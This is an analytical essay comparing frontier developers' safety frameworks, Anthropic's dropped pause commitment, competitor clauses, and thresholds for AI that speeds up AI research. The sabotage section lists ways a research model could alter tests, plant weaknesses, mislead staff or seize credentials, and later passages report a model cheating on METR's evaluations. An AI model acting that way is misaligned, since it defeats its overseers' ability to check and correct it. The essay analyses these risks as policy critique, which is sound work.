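OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones, and judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google's conditions are looser. When judging whether an external release is acceptable, Google may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models, and it may treat security as adequate if it matches the protection given to similar models.

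Matching competitors is a poor rule if every company follows it, because a second company can match the first's weak security and a third can point to both. OpenAI's condition requires it to stay above a competitor's level, but it could still be only slightly better than a very bad competitor. For either company to relax a requirement, a competitor must be similarly capable but need not be safe.

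### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Four other developers published frameworks in 2025 that show how widely the rules can differ. Companies revise these documents often, so the dates matter.

Meta's framework of February 2025 came closest to OpenAI's two levels. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, Meta would limit access to a core research team and would not release the model until further safeguards had reduced the risk. If the model would uniquely enable such an attack and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment, it would stop development. It would also protect the model against theft, as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

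In February 2025, Microsoft required further review and safeguards before deploying a model with high or critical risk. It also promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Amazon's framework, from the same month, concentrated on release. Amazon would not deploy a model that crossed a threshold if safeguards could not adequately reduce the risk.

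xAI took another approach in August 2025. For misuse, it measured how well the safeguards worked, and set a target of answering fewer than one in 20 restricted requests before deployment. This is easier to check than a judgement that risk is "acceptable". But it says nothing about a stolen model whose refusals the thief has removed.

The table compares the main requirements. "Binding" means that the company says it will do something, whether or not anyone else can enforce it.

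| Company | Trigger | Safeguard | Latest permitted moment | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, biology or cyber | Security | During development | Binding |
| OpenAI | High, biology or cyber | Protection against misuse | Before external deployment | Binding |
| OpenAI | High, cyber | Protection against misalignment | Large-scale internal deployment | Binding, but "large-scale" is vague |
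| OpenAI | Critical | Security and other safeguards | During development, with a halt until specified | Binding |
| Google | Critical level, biology or cyber | Security | Before Google accepts the risk of further development | Level recommended; Google can accept alternatives |
| Google | Tracked or Critical level for misuse | Deployment safeguards | Before external deployment | Binding, but Google judges what is acceptable |
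| Meta, 2025 | Significant help with a catastrophic attack | Measures to reduce the risk | Before release | Binding |
| Meta, 2025 | Uniquely enables an attack, with no adequate mitigation | Halt and restricted access | During development | Binding, with security limited by practicality |
| Microsoft, 2025 | High or critical risk | Review and safeguards | Before deployment, with a pause if they are inadequate | Binding |
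| Amazon, 2025 | Critical threshold | Safety and security measures | Before deployment | Binding |
| xAI, 2025 | Planned deployment | Low answer rate on restricted requests | Before deployment | Numerical target |

### How the wording moves the gate

Take a model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended networks, with invented dates. In March, its developer saves the first version with this ability. In April, 20 researchers start using it. In May, it begins to run coding tools across the whole company, and in July, customers get access. The deadline for safeguards depends on a few words:

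| Safeguards are due before | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Further development | March |
| Any deployment, including internal | April |
| Large-scale internal deployment | May, if company-wide use counts |
| External deployment | July |

Here, OpenAI's rule for High cyber models requires security from March, misalignment safeguards probably in May, and misuse protections in July. Google also requires misuse safeguards in July. Its security condition could apply from March, but the full assessment that would show the model had reached the threshold might not happen until shortly before July.

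"Deploy" could refer to the start of internal use in April or the external release in July. OpenAI's framework covers significant agents "deployed only internally", so "before they are deployed" could mean before staff use them. However, the specific requirements for misuse refer to "external deployment", which suggests July. A company that wanted to start internal use quickly would have an obvious reason to prefer the July reading.

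If safeguards are required before "large-scale" deployment, the developer can decide what counts as large-scale. It could extend use to 100 researchers in May, then to 300 in June, and maintain each time that the deployment was still small. A numerical limit would prevent this. A limit on what the model can access would too, and might be more useful, because ten agents with control over a company's servers could be more dangerous than 1,000 without it.

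OpenAI promises to halt "further development" at the Critical level, while Google lists further development among the activities that don't require deployment safeguards. OpenAI's promise could mean stopping one training run, all work on the model, or work on its successors too. A complete stop would make it harder to study the model and build the safeguards needed to resume, but a narrow one could let the company continue most of its research. In August 2026, OpenAI did continue smaller-scale training while its largest planned RL run was on hold.

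### How firm are the promises to stop?

METR found eight policies that commit a company to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the right safeguards can be put in place. That count is out of date, because Anthropic has since dropped its promise to stop training until safeguards were ready.

Counting the policies also hides large differences between them. OpenAI's requires a halt when a model reaches a described ability and no safeguard standard exists. Microsoft's, as written in 2025, required one when the company concluded that it could not sufficiently mitigate a risk. OpenAI's condition is harder to avoid, because the company can't continue by expressing confidence in safeguards it hasn't yet specified. Meta's test was weaker still for a model in training, since it depended on whether the risk could be mitigated in the "proposed deployment context". A company could pass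 by planning a very restricted release, even if the model's weights were badly protected at the time.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave no company a grade above D for existential safety in its summer 2025 index. This category covers plans for keeping much more capable AI under control. A promise to stop is less useful without such a plan, because the company has no clear idea of what would let it start again.

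## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to stop training until safeguards were ready?

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a stricter timing rule than any other large developer. It would not train a model past a dangerous level of ability until it had the security required for that level. It dropped the rule mainly because it thought that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead. Critics reply that a promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it when stopping becomes difficult.

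### How the 2023 rule worked

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. An ASL-1 model, such as a chess program, plainly couldn't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated its 2023 models ASL-2 because they could give some information about weapons, but not reliably enough to be much use. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

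When Anthropic announced the policy, it said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. To pause in time, Anthropic needed warning before a model became dangerous. It therefore planned to test its models each time their "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, grew fourfold. The tests were meant to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

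Suppose danger begins at 60 units, so the tests trigger at 10. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just before it reaches 10 units, finds nothing, and doesn't test again until almost 40. The second test triggers, and Anthropic can still train the model half as much again before reaching 60, while staff study the result.

If a test triggered and the security measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause and investigate. If the test had been too cautious, staff would write a better one and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its leaders would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so it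 could afford a pause.

Anthropic also promised to define the warning signs for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and those for ASL-5 before it trained an ASL-4 model. The order matters because a company that defines "too dangerous" when it already has a promising model has an obvious reason to set the threshold just above that model's capabilities.

### Looser rules in 2024 and 2025

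After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy and found some small failures. It had finished one round of tests three days late. In one area of risk, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, because it had no way to predict such a margin with confidence.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped the fixed margin and instead required Anthropic to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. This was arguably stricter than the original policy, because doubt was now a reason to apply safeguards.

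Anthropic narrowed the pause. If a finished model turned out to need ASL-3 security that wasn't ready, Anthropic could keep the model under interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as an isolated network. If it couldn't do that, it would delete the weights. In the meantime, it would pause training of any model at least as capable. Training could resume once the security was in place, even if the protections against misuse were not. For internal use, Anthropic also replaced intensive attack testing by experts with access controls and monitoring.

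Anthropic dropped its promise about the next level in two steps. Under version 2.0, it only had to check a model against the ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it, rather than define them before training it. Version 2.1, from March 2025, dropped the general promise to define each level before reaching the one below. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities don't appear in neat levels. It would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

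In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4, as it had promised to by then. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After the article came out, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the abilities that would require ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which were still missing. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change its policy at any time, saying that changes needed board approval.

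Both sides were partly right. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, listed abilities expected to require ASL-4, such as substantially helping a moderately resourced state to develop weapons, but Anthropic left the ASL-4 safeguards for "a future update". It had changed the rule through its formal process before the release, so it didn't break the policy then in force. But after the change, Anthropic promised to describe the safeguards for a threshold only before training or deploying a model that reached it, when the company would have the most to lose from setting strict requirements.

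### What Anthropic will do alone under version 3

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic separated what it would do whatever its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 from July, keeps this structure. Leaving aside a threshold for AI that automates research, the two lists look like this:

| Ability | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it recommends to the industry |
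|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Apply such protections to more kinds of request, and advise governments on early detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
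| Could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Publish what it knows about the model's abilities and behaviour, its monitoring, and the risk | Make a strong argument that the model will not do so |

Anthropic expects to meet some of the recommendations, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Nothing on its own list requires training to wait. Three practices are meant to maintain the pressure that the pause used to provide.

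Under the first, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals it considers ambitious but achievable, and grades its own progress. It can change the goals, though it says it will try not to weaken one just because it is failing to meet it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one goal was to become better at finding ways around its own filters than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Setting goals can therefore lead to safety improvements, but no training run had to wait until this one was met.

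Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research. Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic decides, between reports, that an internal model is significantly riskier in these ways than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff may already be using the model by then, so the analysis can expose a bad decision only after the fact.

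Finally, outside experts review some of the reports. Anthropic requires a review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it set up to hold the company to account, asks for one. It also requires one if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. It says it is working towards having reports reviewed more widely. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, but Anthropic doesn't have to wait for them. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, they also need approval from the board and the Trust.

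### The delays it still promises

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, but only for models past the AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

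Anthropic doesn't promise to delay if the race falls between these cases, with some rivals close and at least one careless, or if it can't tell. This is the situation that worries it most, and probably the most likely one. It also doesn't promise to delay a model that could help with biological weapons but hasn't reached the research threshold.

Later versions have not restored the pause. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still stop whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 mainly revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In version 3.4, Anthropic revised the AI research threshold again and promised to disclose when it had removed material from a public report. It also stopped giving the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance,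 and now promises it to at least 200 employees instead.

In late November 2026, Anthropic used the discretion it had kept and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic's own policy now mostly leaves that decision to the company.

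### The argument from competition

Anthropic's main reason for the change runs roughly as follows:

1. The danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If a careful developer pauses, less careful ones will carry on.
3. The careful developer will then fall behind, and lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence others.
4. Therefore a pause by one company could leave the world less safe.

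PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. For example, it was uncertain about biological weapons for a long time, and more powerful models were available by the time its laboratory studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it couldn't easily persuade them when it was unsure itself whether a model had crossed one. Governments had also moved slowly, and politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

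A single company also could not carry out some of the measures alone. Anthropic cited RAND's view that SL5 security was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

I think competition is the main reason. Version 2.0 already addressed the problem of ambiguous tests by requiring Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed the threshold. SL5 is hard to reach, so a pause might last for years, but that is a reason to break the promise only if a long pause would be worse than training without the security. Anthropic argues that it would be, because its rivals would keep training.

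The first premise of that argument is hard to dispute. The second is plausible, though Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Whether the third holds depends on how long the pause lasts and how close the rivals are, since a company with a year's lead could stop for three months and still be ahead.

The word "careful" is also a problem, because whether a developer is careful depends on what it does. One that trains as fast as its rivals, with safeguards no more ready than theirs, has lost much of what made its lead worth protecting. Any company that believes it is more responsible than the others can use the same argument, and most probably believe this. Anthropic can answer that it would still do more safety research and publish more about its risks. That is a reason to judge Anthropic by its research and reports rather than its intentions.

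GovAI and Karnofsky also disagree about what a pause would achieve politically. GovAI thinks it would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have led others to act. Karnofsky expected that in the political climate of early 2026 it would make the company look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He did not rule out that stopping unilaterally might be right in future, but he doubted that anyone could specify the right conditions in advance.

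### Was it ever a binding promise?

Many people saw the policy as a commitment. Critics of the change said Anthropic employees had repeatedly described it to them as an explicit commitment that they should hold the company to. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who described the new approach as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Odysseus had his crew do to him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Karnofsky accepted that it had been easy to see the policy as a commitment and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

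The text supports both readings. In 2023 Anthropic committed in plain words to pause, but it also set out how its board could change the policy, so everyone could expect revisions. Critics say they expected Anthropic to revise the tests and the lists of safeguards, not to remove the link between the two. Karnofsky replies that he always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally.

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, making it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He also credits the company with admitting in advance that it would not keep them. That is better than quietly finding that no model ever reaches a threshold. But the timing supports the critics. Anthropic kept the rule while it required ASL-3 protections, which the company found affordable, and dropped it when its leaders thought models needing much more expensive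 safeguards could arrive within about two years.

The promise helped produce the ASL-3 protections, but it did not last long enough to make Anthropic adopt the more expensive ones.

### What GovAI thinks Anthropic weakened

GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. The losses are in what it promised for the future:

- It no longer implies that it will pause if it can't keep risks acceptable.
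- Security against state attackers, at about SL4, is now only a recommendation to the industry.
- It no longer sets out safeguards for two levels beyond its current models.
- It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, along with cyberattacks, which it had only been assessing.

Less than two months after the last change, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, even though its policy had no threshold for that danger.

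GovAI also notes that Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards, which it could lower if its competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts with modest safeguards and promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them too or it has a clear lead. It is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet the commitments it still makes regardless of what competitors do.

GovAI's writers disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also valued the new reports, especially those on internal models, though Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports. They suggest easy additions, such as requiring the board's approval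 before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain level of ability.

Part of their reassurance is that an escape clause about competitors had always made the pause conditional. That is much truer of version 2.0 than of the original. In 2023 Anthropic said it would not use the dangers of other companies' language models to excuse those of its own, and it allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency.

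### When a rival's recklessness counts as an excuse

Clauses about rivals have become easier to use over time, at least at Anthropic:

| Policy | What a rival must have done | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Scaled up so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent, where AI would help in defence | Substantially loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments |
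| Anthropic, 2024 | Passed a threshold, or come close, without equivalent safeguards and at serious risk to the world | Lower its safeguards, while admitting the overall risk and pressing the US government to act |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing, in most cases | Proceed without a promised delay, unless it has a clear lead or all its rivals are careful |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Relax its own, if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk and it stays more protective than the rival |

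OpenAI must confirm that a rival has developed or released such a model. Anthropic's 2024 clause allowed it to act on a forecast that a rival was about to cross a threshold, so it could have lowered its safeguards before the rival's model existed.

Whether such a clause defeats the purpose of a threshold depends on the safeguard. For example, strict filters that stop customers from getting help with a weapon prevent little if another company has published the weights of an equally capable model, because anyone can already get that help. But if the other company only runs its model on its own servers, it might soon fix its filters, and a developer that had relaxed its own would then be the easier place to get help with a weapon.

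Security against theft is different because it can remain nearly as useful when a rival is careless. In an invented example, a careless rival has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a year, while a careful developer has a 2% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one model gets stolen is 11.8%. If the careful developer lowers its security to match, the chance rises to 19%. This increase of 7.2 percentage points is nearly as large as the 8-point increase there would be without the rival. A badly guarded rival gives thieves a second target, but the first stays almost as valuable until someone has stolen or published the rival's model.

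The excuse is even weaker for a model that might act against its developer's intentions, because one company's uncontrolled model doesn't make another company's model safer.

These clauses therefore make sense for protections against misuse once an equally dangerous model is available and nobody can recall it. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise would lead to about the same result if the company applied it honestly to each safeguard in turn. In its 2024 clause, Anthropic assumed that its own contribution to the risk would be small and did not set that condition.

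## Why is AI that speeds up AI research treated as a trigger?

The few delays that Anthropic still promises apply only to models past its AI research threshold, which is defined by how far a model can automate or speed up AI development. OpenAI and Google have thresholds for the same ability. The companies watch for it alongside weapons and hacking because it could bring every other dangerous ability sooner, even though making a training run more efficient doesn't itself hurt anyone. Another reason is that a developer can make full use of it without releasing the model.

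The worry is a feedback loop:

1. A developer trains a model, and its staff have the model write code, find out why experiments failed and run new ones.
2. This research produces better training methods, better data or faster software.
3. The developer uses the improvements to train a successor, which is more capable than it would otherwise have been, or is ready sooner.
4. The successor is better at research, so the next improvements come faster.

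People call this recursive self-improvement, although no model has to alter itself and humans can still approve every step.

The fourth step isn't guaranteed. Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, pointed out in September 2026 that AI already helps to improve the systems it runs on, and that the open question is whether each round of gains makes the next round of research more effective. In an invented example, a new generation of models takes 12 months without AI's help, and each generation multiplies the speed of research by 1.5. If every generation needs the same amount of research, the next three take 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months. But developers tend to find the easy improvements first. If each generation needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, every generation still takes 12 months. Progress accelerates only if the speed of research grows faster than the amount of research each generation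 needs.

Safeguards required only at release come too late for AI that speeds up AI research. The developer benefits from using the model internally, and may have designed, trained and tested a successor before any customer sees the original. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. In defining its highest threshold, OpenAI gives the example of a new generation taking four weeks. At that pace, a model could be out of date before its release review. A developer might also keep its best research model secret because it is worth more that way than as a product, in which case the review would never happen.

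### Speed, theft and sabotage

If progress speeds up, a company has less time to prepare its safeguards. Suppose it needs six months to build and test a filter against a new kind of misuse. At the 2024 pace, its models gain six months' worth of ability during that time. At five times that pace, they gain two and a half years' worth, and the filter may be obsolete by the time it is ready. OpenAI emphasises the danger that new risks could emerge faster than its current oversight can identify and reduce them. AI could also speed up safety research, which would help with filters and tests, but much less with a secure data centre, which takes years to build.

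Google warns that someone who stole a model able to automate AI research could, with enough computing power, soon reach AI abilities well beyond Google's other thresholds. Few criminals have that much computing power, so the threat comes mainly from states and rival companies. Google also expects the speed-up in research to come from models working inside a company's own systems and procedures, which a thief wouldn't get by copying the weights. It gives this as a reason not to require the most expensive security at the lower of its two research thresholds.

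The third danger is that a model with goals of its own could shape its successors. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of how this might happen. A model doing research could alter the code or results of a test, generate unsuitable training data, plant weaknesses in research software, or mislead staff about how an experiment went. Each change might look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm. If it got past automated checks and human reviewers, it could weaken the safety measures on later models. OpenAI also considers the possibility that research agents get hold of credentials or model weights.

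Theft and faster research are dangerous even if the model does exactly what its developer wants. A model can also sabotage research that isn't getting any faster, for example by corrupting the grading of its successor, so a threshold based on the pace of progress is a poor trigger for controls against sabotage. A developer needs those controls as soon as it lets a model do work that later models will depend on.

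### What each company counts as dangerous

Until April 2025, OpenAI assessed self-improvement as part of a wider category called Model Autonomy, which also covered a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. It then gave self-improvement its own category, arguing that rapid acceleration would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to reverse.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect is like giving every researcher at the company "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI lists two signs of this, and either is enough:

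- The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator is a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI's table of safeguards requires only security controls at the High level. OpenAI thinks that by then it should already have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at the Critical level. At Critical, it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, as it must for biology and cyber.

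In March 2025, Anthropic split its single AI research threshold in two as part of an update about which abilities would require safeguards stronger than ASL-3. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which is roughly the growth in effective compute. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that identified the most pressing risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how it had reduced them.

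Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, replaced the two earlier thresholds with one, which covered AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant doubling the rate at which AI's overall capabilities improve, and it revised the threshold again in July.

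Doubling the rate of progress is harder than doubling staff productivity. If half the time needed for an improvement is staff work and the other half is waiting for computers, doubling the speed of staff work reduces the total time to three quarters of the original, so progress is only a third faster.

Google also has two thresholds. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and progress is, as a result, "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it can take over all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that is making AI more capable, at about the same total cost. "Any team" could mean one team or every team, and a model might meet the first condition perhaps years before the second. The cost condition is also odd, because a company in a race might pay three times as much for a team that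 can work around the clock.

| Threshold | What the model does | What the company must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps every researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would | Apply High-standard security | During development |
| OpenAI, Critical | Does research at a superhuman level, or brings five times the 2024 pace for several months | Halt until it has specified safeguards | During development |
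| Anthropic, AI R&D-4, until February 2026 | Fully automates entry-level AI research | Make a written case that it has dealt with misalignment risks | Once a model crosses the threshold |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5, until February 2026 | Dramatically accelerates effective scaling | Apply safeguards stronger than ASL-3 | Once a model crosses the threshold |
| Anthropic, version 3.1 | Doubles the rate of AI progress | Delay, if it has a clear lead or every comparable rival is careful | During development |
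| Google, acceleration | Has substantially accelerated AI progress | Judge security adequate | Before it accepts the risk of further development |
| | | Make a safety case | Before external or high-risk internal use |
| Google, automation | Replaces a capabilities team at similar cost | The same, with a higher recommended security level | The same |

Google's safety case is the only current requirement in the table aimed directly at what a model might do inside the company. At its lower threshold, for models that can evade basic oversight, Google periodically reassesses the danger. If necessary, it adds safeguards for risky internal uses, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. This suits the danger of sabotage better than the acceleration level does, because Google can act before research speeds up.

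OpenAI also has strong controls on internal use, but they didn't come from its self-improvement threshold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitored all the model's tool use, could block internal use after a failed alignment test, and restricted access before letting staff use Astra widely as a coding agent. It cited Astra's hacking ability and capacity to act autonomously as the reasons for these steps. A model that was just as good at research but poor at hacking might not have triggered them. It might still face scrutiny, because OpenAI's framework suggests a separate report on misalignment safeguards for any High model that can also carry out long, harmful plans without direction.

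### How much progress could happen before OpenAI had to stop?

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, argues that the Critical threshold would take effect far too late. OpenAI doesn't define "several months", so the critique assumes six. Six months at five times the 2024 pace would produce as much progress as 30 months at the 2024 pace, 24 more than the company would otherwise have made. The critique rounds the 30 months up to about three years.

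OpenAI's example is shortening the step from o1 to o3, two of its earlier reasoning models, to four weeks, which implies that the step originally took about 20 weeks. At that pace, six such steps would fit into six months, and by then the model that started the acceleration would be several generations old.

The calculation favors OpenAI in one respect, because it assumes that the pace of research jumps straight from normal to five times normal and stays there. A gradual acceleration would allow more progress. If research ran at twice the 2024 pace for six months, 3.5 times for the next six, and five times for the six after that, the company would make 63 months of progress in a year and a half before it met the lagging indicator.

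OpenAI's framework partly addresses this because the lagging indicator is only one of two. The other, a leading indicator, is a superhuman research agent. If OpenAI recognised such an agent on the day it finished training, it would have to halt before the agent had accelerated anything. OpenAI also requires extra safeguards for models that it forecasts will reach Critical. The 30-month scenario could therefore happen if both the leading indicator and the forecasts failed.

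The critique dismisses the leading indicator because a model better than the best human researchers already exists by the time OpenAI has to act, and because OpenAI gives no benchmark or method for identifying one. The first objection is overstated, since a company can still secure such a model before using it. The second is much more serious. Without a test, OpenAI could keep concluding that its agent was not quite superhuman because it was brilliant at running experiments but mediocre at choosing them.

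The two indicators also leave a gap. Thousands of copies of a competent agent might together make research four times as fast as in 2024. That would meet neither indicator, because no single copy would be superhuman and the speedup would be less than fivefold. OpenAI could rate the model High for a year while making four years' worth of progress, and the self-improvement table would require only security controls.

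The critique prefers Anthropic's doubling threshold because it would cover that case. Anthropic's and OpenAI's multiples aren't directly comparable, since Anthropic measures against the average for 2018 to 2024 and OpenAI against 2024 alone. Anthropic's threshold also describes a result, so the company may have to watch progress for some time before it knows that the rate has doubled. A full year at double speed produces two years of progress. Google's acceleration level has the same weakness, since a model can't meet it until people have used the model to accelerate development. Google's alert thresholds are supposed to give earlier warning, and Google DeepMind (2025) says that, as part of ordinary development, it applies safeguards before models reach the Critical levels.

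The critique also argues against the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival is careless. OpenAI may do so only if overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise. That would be very hard to show for AI that speeds up AI research, because a rival's reckless research doesn't make OpenAI's own model any less likely to sabotage its successor.

### Would a measurable threshold work better?

OpenAI doesn't define a "generational" improvement or explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent. Even the best-studied part of AI progress is hard to measure. The critique cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how quickly pretraining algorithms become more efficient, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If the ordinary pace is uncertain by a factor of three, researchers could easily miss the start of an acceleration or see one that isn't there. Many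 recent gains have also come from reinforcement learning and tool use, where measurements are worse.

The critique therefore proposes replacing OpenAI's threshold with METR's "time horizon". METR gives a model software tasks and records how long each would take a skilled person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A good researcher might take two months to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept, so the critique suggests halting when the time horizon reaches two months. It concedes that the figure is somewhat arbitrary, but a company that commits to a number in advance has less room to argue later. Assuming that the time horizon doubles about every 3.5 months, the critique expressed hope that the world had about two years to prepare.

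A month later, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated, and that the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours. The last column below shows how long a model would take to reach a 350-hour time horizon if its time horizon kept doubling every 3.5 months.

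| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | Time until the proposed halt |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | About 17 months |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | About 8 months |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Less than 6 weeks |

The confidence interval for the middle estimate was 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. A company that wanted to keep going would choose the estimate in the first row, and nobody could easily prove it wrong. OpenAI could not have used this measurement to decide whether to halt, although putting a number on a threshold makes it easier to argue about in public.

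The critique's demand for outside evaluators holds up better against this. The critique noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology and cyber but none for self-improvement. Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the model, including its raw reasoning. METR couldn't reliably estimate Sol's time horizon, but it still concluded that Sol didn't enable fully automated AI research and fell short of OpenAI's Critical level. Independent evaluators can reach a judgement like this by combining several kinds of evidence, even when no single measurement is good enough. They still depend on the developer for access, and OpenAI makes the final decision.

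### How the companies rate their current models

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4. It said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had anticipated this problem when it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, and had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6. This approach was sensible because the company could study the danger without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

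In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 protections. But he thought Anthropic's process for making such decisions was breaking down and wouldn't reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. Two weeks after its decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold. A model that could do all the work of a junior researcher would not meet the new threshold unless it also doubled the rate of AI progress.

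By September, Anthropic's chief executive thought AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its next generation (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He says this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and warns that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control these systems. If he is right, Anthropic can't be far from its own threshold, and Google's condition of "substantially accelerating" progress may be close too. But "drastically" isn't a measurement, and rapid acceleration supports his argument for slower development.

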